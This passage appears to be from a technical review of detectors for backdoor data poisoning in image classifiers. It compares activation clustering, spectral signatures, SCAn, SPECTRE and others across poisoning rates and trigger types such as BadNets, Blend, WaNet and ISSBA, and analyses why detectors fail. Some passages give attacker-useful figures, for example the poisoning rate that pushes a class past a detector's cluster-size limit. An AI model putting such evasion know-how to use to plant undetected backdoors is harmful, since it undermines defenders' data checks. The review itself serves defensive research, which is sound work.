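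CCA-UD also worked well on other datasets. On traffic signs, its true-positive rate stayed above 94 per cent for contaminated fractions from 5 to 55 per cent. On clothing images, it found every poisoned sample at fractions from 6.9 to 45 per cent. These figures are averages over only the attacks with a success rate above 90 per cent, so they don't show how the method handles weaker backdoors.

CCA-UD's false alarm rate on MNIST is less impressive. It flagged about 5 per cent of clean samples, the rate its threshold was set to give. With a contaminated fraction of 2.5 per cent, there are about 154 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones, so the method would flag roughly 140 poisoned images and 3,000 clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged only 0.3 per cent of the samples in clean classes.

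Cluster Impurity, an older method that Guo and colleagues also tested, blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network's predictions change, so it doesn't need the size test. Against the 3 × 3 trigger, its AUROC was still 0.953 at a contaminated fraction of 55 per cent. But the method works only if blurring destroys the trigger. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* also notes that the number of clusters the method selects is very sensitive to the number of feature dimensions.

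### From the poisoning rate to the contaminated fraction

Most papers report the poisoning rate, but the tests above respond to the contaminated fraction. The conversion is simple for an all-to-one attack that relabels existing samples. Suppose that a training set has N samples and that the target class originally makes up a share q of them. The attacker takes pN samples from other classes, adds the trigger and gives them the target label. The class now holds qN clean and pN poisoned samples, so its contaminated fraction is

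e = pN / (qN + pN) = p / (q + p).

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so q is 0.10. A poisoning rate of 1 per cent gives a contaminated fraction of 0.01/0.11, or 9.1 per cent, in the class that the detector examines. Rates of 5 and 10 per cent, which may sound moderate, give 33.3 and 50 per cent.

Rearranging the formula shows that a class reaches a contaminated fraction c when the poisoning rate is qc/(1 − c). If a detector ignores any cluster that holds more than 35 per cent of its class, an attacker on CIFAR-10 can exceed that limit by poisoning about 5.4 per cent of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred equal classes, the attacker needs only a tenth as much poison, about 0.54 per cent, because there are ten times as many classes.

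The formula also helps reconcile some published results. *ASSET* (2023) reports that most earlier detectors worked better at small poisoning rates and failed as the rate increased, whereas Guo and colleagues found that activation clustering failed when the poison was scarce. The results disagree partly because the denominators differ, since a "small" poisoning rate of 1 per cent across CIFAR-10 gives a contaminated fraction of 9.1 per cent in the target class. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) describes both activation clustering and spectral signatures as quite sensitive to poisoning rates between 1 and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. In an all-to-one attack, those rates correspond to contaminated fractions between 9.1 and 50 per cent.

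### One attack at three poisoning rates

Tamang ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a solid 3 × 3 square near the bottom right corner, and the attack relabelled images from other classes as the target class. For each poisoning rate, Tamang trained a small residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers) from five random starting points (seeds). The clustering detector reduced the features to ten dimensions with PCA, ran k-means, and flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35 per cent of the class.

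| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Contaminated fraction | Attack success rate | Clustering, true-positive rate | Spectral signatures, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
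| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 |

On CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent poison, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the clustering detector flagged none of the 50,000 training images with any seed. Tamang attributes this to the size limit, because two clusters that each held about half of the target class would both exceed it. On PneumoniaMNIST, the target class was a larger share of the training set to begin with, so at the same poisoning rate only 28 per cent of the class was poisoned, and the detector found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images.

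Tamang did not check how k-means had divided the CIFAR-10 class before the limit took effect, so the explanation is unconfirmed. Guo and colleagues' MNIST result at 35.9 per cent makes it more plausible, because the clusters were nearly perfect and the size test still rejected them. But MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10, so the clusters may have been worse in Tamang's experiment.

Raising the limit would not be a safe fix, because the detector already produced false alarms on clean data. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged no images with three of the seeds, but 1,731 (3.46 per cent of the dataset) and 1,499 (3.00 per cent) with the other two. Tamang has no explanation for the difference between seeds. These counts equal 34.6 and 30.0 per cent of a single 5,000-image class, so each could come from a natural split within one class that fell under the 35 per cent limit. The detector raised no false alarms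 on clean PneumoniaMNIST data.

Lowering the limit can instead make the method miss attacks. A limit of 29 per cent would have removed both false alarms if they came from single classes, but it would probably also have missed the attack with 5 per cent poison, where a third of the class was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the smaller clusters in clean and poisoned classes can be about the same size, so no fixed limit can reliably separate the two kinds of class.

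Tamang proposes averaging each image's clustering flag and spectral rank. On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.968 and 0.963 at the two lower poisoning rates. At 10 per cent its AUROC was 0.545, the same as the spectral detector's alone, because the clustering flag was zero for every image and so did not change the ranking. Tamang also tried flagging an image only when both detectors flagged it, with the spectral detector limited to the top tenth of each class. In one PneumoniaMNIST run, this cut the true-positive rate from 100 to 61.7 per cent, because about 16 per cent of the class was poisoned and at most 10 per cent could be flagged.

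### Why the spectral score should fade

Spectral signatures doesn't form clusters, so the size limit cannot explain its decline. Tamang does not give a reason for it, but the way the score is calculated suggests one. The explanation that follows is an inference from the algorithm, not a finding of the study.

Tran and colleagues score each sample by its squared distance from the class average along one direction. Suppose this direction runs from the average of the clean samples to the average of the poisoned ones, a distance Δ away. If a fraction e of the class is poisoned, the class average is eΔ from the clean average and (1 − e)Δ from the poisoned one. A small poisoned group is therefore far from the class average, and the clean majority is close to it. As e increases, the class average moves towards the poisoned group.

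Squaring the distances gives a typical score of (1 − e)²Δ² for poisoned samples and e²Δ² for clean ones, if the spread within each group is small enough to ignore. The same two factors appear in the appendix to Tran and colleagues' paper. The ratio of the scores is

((1 − e) / e)² = (q / p)².

For CIFAR-10 with 1, 5 and 10 per cent poison, the ratios are 100, 4 and 1 respectively. Spread within the groups adds to both scores, which brings the first two ratios closer to 1.

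At a ratio of 1, the two groups lie equally far from the class average, on opposite sides. Squaring removes the sign that shows which side a sample is on, so the score doesn't distinguish the groups even if the features separate them perfectly. K-means could still find both groups in such a class. If more than half of the class is poisoned, the ratio falls below 1 and the clean samples become the outliers. Tran and colleagues' guarantee applies only when less than half of the class is poisoned, so neither case contradicts it.

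A ratio of 4 should still produce a good ranking, but the reported AUROC at 5 per cent poison is only 0.811. Much of the drop comes from how Tamang calculated the AUROC. Tamang replaced each score with its percentile rank within the class, then pooled the ranks from all ten classes. Some images in every clean class must therefore rank near the top, as high as poisoned images in the target class. Even if every poisoned image outranked every clean image in its own class, the pooled AUROC could reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three poisoning rates.

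Calculated from the pooled figures and the class sizes, the AUROC within the target class is about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The ranking was therefore still good when a third of the class was poisoned and collapsed only when half was, as the ratio predicts. On PneumoniaMNIST, the highest possible values are 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost the same as the reported 0.986, 0.940 and 0.894, so nearly all of the apparent decline is due to pooling.

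However, pooling exposes a practical weakness of spectral ranks, which can order the images within a class well without indicating which class is poisoned. In one PneumoniaMNIST run with 5 per cent poison, selecting as many top-ranked images as there were poisoned ones recovered only 31.1 per cent of the poison. A perfect ranking within each class would have done no better, because the images at the top of the clean class take up most of the places.

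### Attack success after a spectral defence

If this account is right, spectral signatures should do badly on datasets with many small classes, where poisoned images soon outnumber clean ones in the target class. Abad and colleagues compared defences across several attacks and networks, and their results for CIFAR-100 fit this prediction. Each CIFAR-100 class originally held 1 per cent of the images. The contaminated fractions below apply to attacks that relabel images.

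| Poisoning rate | Contaminated fraction | Predicted ratio of poisoned to clean scores | Average attack success rate after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.3% | 4 | 41.4% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 1 | 63.5% |
| 5% | 83.3% | 0.04 | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 0.0025 | 95.3% |

At 5 per cent poison, the predicted score of a clean image is 25 times that of a poisoned one, so the defence would mainly remove clean images from the target class. But Abad and colleagues measured how often the backdoor worked after the defence, and did not report which images were removed. The mix of attacks in their averages also changes with the poisoning rate. They ran the clean-label attack at fewer rates than the others, because altering every image in a CIFAR-100 class poisons only 1 per cent of the dataset.

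Attack success also tends to rise with the poisoning rate when there is no defence. *BackdoorBench* (2024) compared rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and found an upward trend for most attacks, both without a defence and after activation clustering or spectral signatures. Tamang also found that the undefended backdoor became more reliable on CIFAR-10 as the amount of poison increased. Abad and colleagues report undefended success rates only as averages over all poisoning rates, so readers can't subtract this effect from their results.

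*BackdoorBench* gives another reason for the trend, which is that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned samples when the dataset contains more of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the poison leaves 5 poisoned images out of 50, but 500 out of 5,000. Those 500 may be enough to plant the backdoor again when the defender retrains, even though the detector's true-positive rate is the same in both cases.

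## Results across kinds of trigger

Most of the experiments described so far used a small solid patch or a few altered pixels as the trigger. Attackers can use many other kinds of trigger, and a detector that works on patches may fail on them. The attacks compared below are all-to-one and relabel their poisoned images, so they differ mainly in the kind of trigger.

### The main kinds of trigger

In recent papers, "BadNets" usually means an attack that puts the same patch of pixels in the same place in every poisoned image.

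The Blend attack mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon at 20 per cent opacity.

WaNet warps the image, shifting its contents by small distances, rather than adding a pattern. The warp changes different pixel values in different images, so Hou and colleagues class the attack as sample-specific. WaNet also adds cover samples to the training set, which are images with a similar distortion but correct labels, so the network can't treat every warped image as a member of the target class.

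Two other attacks compute a separate pattern for each image. ISSBA (also called SSBA) uses steganography, which hides a message in a picture, and its changes are invisible to the eye. The input-aware attack (also called IAD or Dynamic) adjusts the trigger to the content of each image. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that tailoring the trigger to each sample makes a backdoor harder to isolate by general analysis.

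Feature clustering may still detect sample-specific triggers, even though they share no fixed set of pixels. To assign new triggered images to the target class, the network must learn something that the poisoned images have in common. That shared response may appear in the features even when the trigger is invisible in the images.

### Faint triggers and separated features

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each trigger changes the image and how far it separates poisoned from clean images in the model's features. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. BppAttack, the fourth trigger, slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the image. The silhouette scores use the true poisoned and clean groups as the two clusters, so they measure how far apart the groups are, whether or not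 k-means would find them.

| Trigger | Mean squared pixel change (× 10⁻⁴) | Silhouette score, 5% poisoning rate | Silhouette score, lower poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 26.4 | 0.507 | 0.355 (0.3%) |
| Blend | 80.1 | 0.473 | 0.276 (0.3%) |
| WaNet | 7.2 | 0.382 | 0.378 (2%) |
| BppAttack | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.371 (2%) |

The BadNets patch changes the image about 30 times as much as BppAttack does, yet the two attacks have almost the same silhouette score at a 5 per cent poisoning rate. Blend changes the image most and has a slightly lower score than either. Across 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, measures of image change and measures of feature separation had an average correlation close to zero (−0.09 within datasets). How faint a trigger looks is therefore a poor predictor of whether a feature-clustering detector can find it.

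WaNet has the lowest silhouette score at 5 per cent poison, but Tajalli and colleagues found that its poisoned images split into subgroups by source class. This split lowers the score, because the score treats all the poisoned images as one cluster. When they compared each source class's poisoned images separately with the clean images of the target class, WaNet's poison was further from the clean images than Blend's. WaNet's low score therefore comes partly from scatter among the poisoned images, which could also cause problems for a detector that looks for exactly two groups.

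Tajalli and colleagues calculated these silhouette scores after reducing the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting technique that distorts distances, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers.

### Four triggers with 150 poisoned images

Qi and colleagues ran four detectors on the same attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small residual network with 64 features in its last hidden layer. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, 0.3 per cent of the training set and about 3 per cent of the target class. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last four columns give the share of poisoned images each detector removed.

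| Trigger | Attack success rate | Silhouette score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0.39 | 0.0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison for all four triggers, so the features did distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Activation clustering worked reliably only on the patch. The ISSBA backdoor still worked on 95.3 per cent of triggered images after activation clustering and retraining, the same rate as before.

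Some of SPECTRE's advantage comes from the setup. Qi and colleagues gave SPECTRE and spectral signatures the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know, but did not give it to activation clustering or SCAn. SPECTRE removed 1.5 times that number of images from a single class, while spectral signatures removed as many from every class and so discarded over 4 per cent of the clean images. However, Qi and colleagues trained each backdoored model with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and reported the better result for each defence, so even the zeros for activation clustering are the better of two results.

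The zeros for ISSBA and Blend also show that k-means failed to isolate the poisoned images. This version of activation clustering removed any cluster that held less than 35 per cent of its class, and a cluster of only the 150 poisoned images would have held about 3 per cent. But the detector removed no images at all, clean or poisoned, so k-means must have split the target class into two clusters above that limit. In the experiments where poison filled half the class, by contrast, the size limit was to blame.

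An idealised calculation shows how k-means can miss a group that is clearly separate. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Suppose that poison makes up a fraction e of the class and that its average lies a distance Δ from the clean average. Separating the two groups reduces the mean squared distance by e(1 − e)Δ². Suppose also that the class as a whole varies along some unrelated direction, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cutting the class in half along that direction reduces the mean squared distance by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². K-means should prefer the correct split only if

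e(1 − e)Δ² > 0.64σ².

Δ must exceed about 4.7σ with 150 poisoned images and about 3.5σ with 300. When half of the class is poisoned, 1.6σ is enough. SPECTRE avoids much of this problem because whitening scales down the directions in which clean images vary widely.

Qi and colleagues also repeated the test with 300 poisoned images. The share that activation clustering removed rose from 30.6 to 95.7 per cent on Dynamic and from 0 to 85.3 per cent on Blend, but stayed at 0 on ISSBA. On Blend, however, it also discarded 16.1 per cent of the clean images, or about 8,000, to remove some 256 poisoned ones. SCAn now removed at least 94.7 per cent of the poisoned images for every trigger, including Blend.

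Spectral signatures, however, fell from 63.5 to 19.3 per cent on ISSBA when the number of poisoned images doubled. The score should weaken as poisoned images approach half of the class, but here they still made up less than 6 per cent of it, so that cannot explain the drop. Qi and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

The share of poison removed doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. With 150 poisoned images, the spectral signatures method left about 55 ISSBA images in the training set, and the backdoor worked 1.1 per cent of the time after retraining. The method left about 18 Dynamic images, but that backdoor worked 72.4 per cent of the time. A detector may therefore need a higher true-positive rate against some triggers than against others.

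WaNet is missing from this comparison because it needs more poisoned images. Qi and colleagues had to poison 2 per cent of the training set to get a backdoor that worked reasonably often. They did not report detector results for it, but its poisoned images were clearly separate from the clean ones in a t-SNE plot of the features.

### The same triggers at a 10 per cent poisoning rate

Hou and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, so about half of the target class was poisoned. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used the same dataset and poisoning rate with PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant of ResNet-18. The first three results columns show true-positive rates, and the last shows the highest silhouette score that Yuan and colleagues found in any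 convolutional layer.

| Trigger | Activation clustering (Hou and colleagues) | Activation clustering (Yuan and colleagues) | SCAn (Yuan and colleagues) | Silhouette score (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 0.529 |
| Blend | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.485 |
| WaNet | 90.4% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.544 |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.497 |
| Input-aware | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.457 |

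Hou and colleagues found that activation clustering caught nearly all the poisoned samples from every trigger in the table except Blend. It also caught over 99 per cent of those from two other triggers, Trojan and the sparse, invisible SIBA. Yuan and colleagues found that a method of the same name caught none. Both groups nominally used the same attacks, dataset and poisoning rate, and their networks were very similar, so the most likely cause of the difference is how each group decided which clusters to flag.

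Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poisoning rate caused the failure. A size limit like the 35 per cent one in Tamang's experiment would explain this, since poison filled half of the class in both experiments. For BadNets, Blend and ISSBA, Yuan and colleagues' detector didn't flag any clean images either, which fits a limit that blocked every cluster. They did not test this explanation by changing the rule.

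Hou and colleagues can't have used a 35 per cent limit, since the clusters they correctly flagged held about half of the target class. Their false positives suggest a rule that picks whichever class stands out most. The detector flagged almost no clean images when the attack was BadNets, ISSBA, WaNet or the input-aware attack. With no poisoned images, it flagged 7.3 per cent of the training set, about 3,650 images. With Blend, it flagged 6.1 per cent of the clean images, about 2,700, and none of the poisoned ones. It therefore behaved much as it did on unpoisoned data, as though the Blend class had not stood out.

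Activation clustering's zero on Blend is at least as likely to come from its decision rule as from overlap between the poison and clean images in the features. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Blend had a silhouette score of 0.485 in the best layer, and SCAn caught 99.6 per cent of the poison, though the networks and layers in the two experiments may differ enough to matter.

Yuan and colleagues' results for spectral signatures need a similar correction. The reported rates imply that the detector flagged only about 1,420 images in each test, although there were 5,000 poisoned ones, so its true-positive rate couldn't exceed about 28 per cent. The rate was 16.8 per cent for BadNets, 28.0 per cent for Blend and 27.1 per cent for ISSBA. About 98 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned for Blend and about 95 per cent for ISSBA, but nearly all were clean for WaNet and the input-aware attack.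 This difference may not mean that those two triggers are harder to separate, because the outliers can come from a clean group when half of the class is poisoned.

### ISSBA: from 0 to 99.9 per cent

Activation clustering removed none of the ISSBA poison in Qi and colleagues' experiments but 99.9 per cent of it in Hou and colleagues' experiment. At least four differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

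The most obvious explanation is the difference in the amount of poison. Hou and colleagues poisoned about 5,000 images and Qi and colleagues 150, and the calculation above shows that k-means needs a much smaller gap between groups when they are equal in size. Guo and colleagues also found on MNIST that the clusters improved as the contaminated fraction rose. Qi and colleagues' test with 300 images, a partial check, does not support this explanation for ISSBA. However, 300 images are less than 6 per cent of the class, so the result could still change at 10 or 20 per cent.

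The networks also differ. ResNet-18 is much larger than ResNet-20 and has 512 features in its last hidden layer instead of 64, so it may represent the hidden pattern more distinctly. Neither study ran activation clustering on ISSBA with both networks.

Different decision rules cannot by themselves explain the zero in Qi and colleagues' experiment, because a cluster with 3 per cent of the class would have passed the size limit. They can account for the difference between Yuan and colleagues, who found nothing at 10 per cent poison, and Hou and colleagues, who found almost everything. Other parts of the implementation, such as how each group reduced the features before clustering, could still have affected the clusters.

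Finally, the two groups may have planted slightly different triggers. ISSBA uses a trained encoder to hide its message, and a different encoder or training run could leave a stronger or weaker trace. Neither group tested this.

The amount of poison is a plausible explanation, but it has not been established. An experiment could settle most of the question by using one implementation each of ISSBA and activation clustering, increasing the number of poisoned images from 150 to 5,000 on both networks, and comparing the clusters with the true list of poisoned images before applying any rule.

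### Which triggers are hard for other detectors

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that patches are the easiest triggers to detect and blended images the hardest. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this because it ran several feature-based detectors on the same attacks ten times each. It used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and gave the methods that need trusted images 30 per class. Beatrix compares products of activations with those of trusted images, and FLARE, Hou and colleagues' method, clusters activations from many layers. FTrojan alters an image's frequency components. The table gives true-positive rates.

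| Trigger | Poisoning rate | SCAn | Beatrix | SPECTRE | FLARE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | Wrong class | 62.4% | 94.8% | 7.0% | 98.2% |
| Blend | 1% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| BppAttack | 1% | Wrong class | 98.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% |
| FTrojan | 5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ISSBA | 5% | 95.9% | 87.9% | 80.4% | 0.9% | 100.0% |
| WaNet | 5% | 90.0% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 1.4% | 99.9% |

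At the same poisoning rate, every detector in the table did better on Blend than on BadNets, so the order from Qi and colleagues' experiment doesn't hold. In their test with 150 images, SCAn removed 99.1 per cent of the BadNets poison and none of the Blend poison, but here it failed to identify the poisoned class for BadNets and caught 96.4 per cent of Blend. Qi and colleagues flagged a class when SCAn's score exceeded e, a much lower threshold than the original paper's e². That may be why SCAn did so well on BadNets in their test, but it makes the failure on Blend harder to explain.

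WaNet is more consistently hard to detect. Among the five triggers compared above at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, SCAn had its lowest true-positive rate on WaNet in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Activation clustering also had its lowest rate on WaNet in Hou and colleagues' experiment, if Blend is excluded. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Beatrix and SPECTRE detected little more than half of WaNet's poisoned samples. The subgroups that Tajalli and colleagues observed and the cover samples, which made up another 10 per cent of the training set, could both contribute to this. None of these studies removed the cover samples to measure their effect.

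SPECTRE's result on WaNet is especially weak given that Yang and colleagues supplied both the target class and the number of poisoned images. SPECTRE flagged exactly that number of images, so for every poisoned image it missed, it flagged a clean one. Qi and colleagues had let it remove 50 per cent more images than were poisoned. A third of the target class was poisoned in the WaNet and ISSBA tests, compared with 3 per cent in Qi and colleagues' experiment. This higher proportion may also have distorted SPECTRE's estimate of normal variation.

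The results for FLARE are harder to reconcile. Hou and colleagues reported that it caught nearly all the ISSBA poison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at poisoning rates from 2 to 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues used the same dataset and kind of network with a poisoning rate in that range, but FLARE caught 0.9 per cent of the poison and flagged 49.7 per cent of the clean images. FLARE splits the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one, so it may have flagged the wrong one in Yang and colleagues' test. Differences in how the two groups trained the network or generated the trigger could explain why.

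SCR, Yang and colleagues' own method, caught at least 98.2 per cent of the poisoned images for each of these triggers. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of the features of trusted images from the same class that best matches the image's own features, and subtracts it. It then looks for a direction in which many of the remainders in one class are shifted together. Replacing the weighted average with a plain class average lowered the mean true-positive rate across Yang and colleagues' twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, including clean-label ones, from 99.7 to 90.5 per cent. Removing the step that first selects suspicious classes raised the false-positive rate from 2 to 47 per cent.

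SCR's success suggests that the features contained enough information to find the poison in every row of the table, including those where older detectors failed. But Yang and colleagues, who designed SCR, also ran the detectors it was compared with. Hou and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues likewise ran the comparisons between their own methods and competitors. FLARE's results were near-perfect in one paper and near zero in another, which is a reason to wait for a test by a group that designed neither SCR nor FLARE.

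## Trigger size, opacity and position

A feature-clustering detector works only on features, so a trigger's size, opacity and position affect detection only by changing those features. The change need not be proportional to how much of the image the trigger covers.

The first layer of a network computes weighted sums of pixel values, so a trigger that changes each pixel i by δᵢ changes a sum with weights wᵢ by Σwᵢδᵢ. In an invented example, every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. A solid 3 × 3 patch changes nine pixels by 1 each, and if the network has learned positive weights at those pixels, the sum rises by 4.5. A faint overlay changes all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 greyscale picture by 0.05. The sum typically changes by about 0.8 if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the overlay, because most of the effects cancel, but by 25.6 if the signs match it. The size of the change therefore depends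 on what the network learned in training, and later layers can amplify or suppress it.

A larger shift doesn't always make poison easier to find, because detection depends on how far a patched 7 remains from the genuine 1s after the trigger has moved it towards them. A trigger only just strong enough to change the network's answer could leave the 7 further from the 1s than a trigger that moves it in among them.

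### Distance and spread

A simple model shows how far apart clean and poisoned samples must be for a detector to separate them. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of each, and their averages are a distance D apart. Along the line between the averages, each group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A detector that splits the class at the midpoint misclassifies a share Φ(−D/(2s)) of each group, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

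The last two columns of the table show the same boundary applied to a class of 1,000 samples, only 3 per cent of which are poisoned.

| D/s | Share on the wrong side | Poisoned samples flagged (of 30) | Clean samples flagged (of 970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 29 | 22 |
| 2 | 16% | 25 | 154 |
| 1 | 31% | 21 | 299 |

At a D/s of 2, the detector catches most of the poisoned samples but flags about six clean samples for every poisoned one. A boundary closer to the poisoned samples would discard fewer clean samples but miss more poisoned ones.

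This is an illustration, since real features rarely follow bell curves of equal width. The midpoint is also a generous assumption, because when poisoned samples are this scarce, k-means tends to split the clean group in half unless the gap is very wide.

### One pixel at six strengths

The clearest test of a trigger's strength uses a one-pixel trigger, the smallest possible. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) added 1,000 poisoned aeroplane images to CIFAR-10's 5,000 bird images. They brightened one pixel in each poisoned image by the same amount in all three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied this amount and kept the pixel's position, the number of poisoned images, the two classes and the network (ResNet-20) the same.

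They compared their own method, Cluster Impurity, with spectral signatures and activation clustering. The fourth column below can be derived from their reported false-positive rates because all of activation clustering's false positives were birds.

| Added brightness | Spectral signatures, true-positive rate | Activation clustering, true-positive rate | Activation clustering, share of clean birds flagged | Cluster Impurity, true-positive rate |
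|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.3% | 62.2% | 57% | 96.2% |
| 0.20 | 48.3% | 69.1% | 40% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 47.4% | 76.3% | 40% | 97.9% |
| 0.30 | 55.8% | 74.1% | 37% | 97.6% |
| 0.35 | 66.6% | 85.1% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 0.40 | 61.6% | 84.7% | 36% | 98.5% |

Xiang and colleagues gave activation clustering a large advantage in this test by applying it only to the poisoned class and counting whichever cluster contained more of the poison. Even so, at the lowest strength that cluster held 62 per cent of the poisoned images and 57 per cent of the clean ones, barely better than a random division. It was also the larger of the two clusters, so a rule that removes the smaller one would have removed the cluster with fewer poisoned images. At the other strengths the chosen cluster held between 42 and 46 per cent of the class, above the 35 per cent size limit that some versions of the method use.

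Spectral signatures performed even worse. Xiang and colleagues set the method's threshold to discard half of all clean images, and flagging images at random at that rate would catch half of the poisoned ones.

Cluster Impurity uses all the features instead of reducing them to ten dimensions. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a class as a combination of bell-shaped groups. It chooses the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. At a brightness of 0.25, it found 18 groups across the ten classes. It then uses its blurring test to decide which groups to flag. It removed no more than 5 per cent of the clean images in any class.

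The blurring step only chooses between groups, so the groups must already have been nearly pure. The features therefore separated the poisoned images, and activation clustering lost that separation when it reduced the features or ran k-means. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), which reports the same experiment, notes that the poisoned images sat together in a low-dimensional projection but were surrounded by clean ones. Cluster Impurity changes the number of dimensions, the clustering algorithm and the number of groups at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most.

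In their 2021 overview, Guo and colleagues conclude from this work that k-means can separate poison with a visible trigger but often fails when the trigger is subtle. The evidence for subtle triggers is in the table. For visible ones, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* reports only that all three detectors did well on the brighter pixels and shapes from Tran and colleagues' experiments, and gives no figures. Attack success was also not held constant. It was above 80 per cent even at the lowest strength, so a failed backdoor can't explain the missed poison, but small differences in how well the network learned each trigger may have contributed.

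In a second experiment, a stronger trigger did not always improve detection. Xiang and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of three source classes and labelled them all as birds. Activation clustering's true-positive rate rose from 57.0 per cent at the lowest trigger strength to 86.7 per cent at 0.30, then fell to 63.6 per cent at 0.40. At 0.25, the cluster it removed contained 67.3 per cent of the poisoned images and nearly every clean bird image. The other cluster must have held about 980 images, nearly all poisoned, which is close to the number from one source class. K-means had probably separated one source class's poisoned images from everything else, and a stronger trigger doesn't help much if the largest split in the class is between two groups of poisoned images.

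### Local and full-image patterns

To compare triggers of different sizes, Guo and colleagues attacked the same MNIST classifier with a 3 × 3 patch and with a ramp, a faint gradient that brightens the whole image from left to right. They used similar contaminated fractions for both and counted only attacks that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The table gives each detector's average AUROC.

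| Detector | 3 × 3 patch | Full-image ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| SCAn | 0.848 | 0.868 |
| Beatrix | 0.991 | 0.908 |
| Cluster Impurity | 0.964 | 0.178 |
| CCA-UD | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Trigger size made almost no difference to how well activation clustering, SCAn or CCA-UD worked. Cluster Impurity failed on the ramp trigger because the blurring in its decision step leaves a smooth gradient intact.

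SCAn's averages obscure a similar problem. At a contaminated fraction of 5 per cent, its AUROC was 0.987 for the patch and 0.999 for the ramp, but it flagged 69.6 per cent of the patched images and only 30.0 per cent of the ramp images. These rates are close to what it would achieve by flagging seven of the ten target classes for the patch and three for the ramp. It ranked the ramp images almost perfectly but usually failed to mark their class as suspicious.

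The comparison controls for more factors than most, but it tests only one patch and one gradient on a very simple dataset. The two triggers also differ in shape and contrast as well as size.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured the feature shift itself. A vision transformer divides an image into square pieces and computes a separate vector, called a token, for each. It also keeps a summary token, which gathers information from the others and determines the final answer. For each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues ran the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference:

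r = average of (features with trigger − features without trigger).

They then tested whether this direction controls the backdoor. In 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90 per cent of the time, they altered the weights so that the network could no longer write anything along r. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point.

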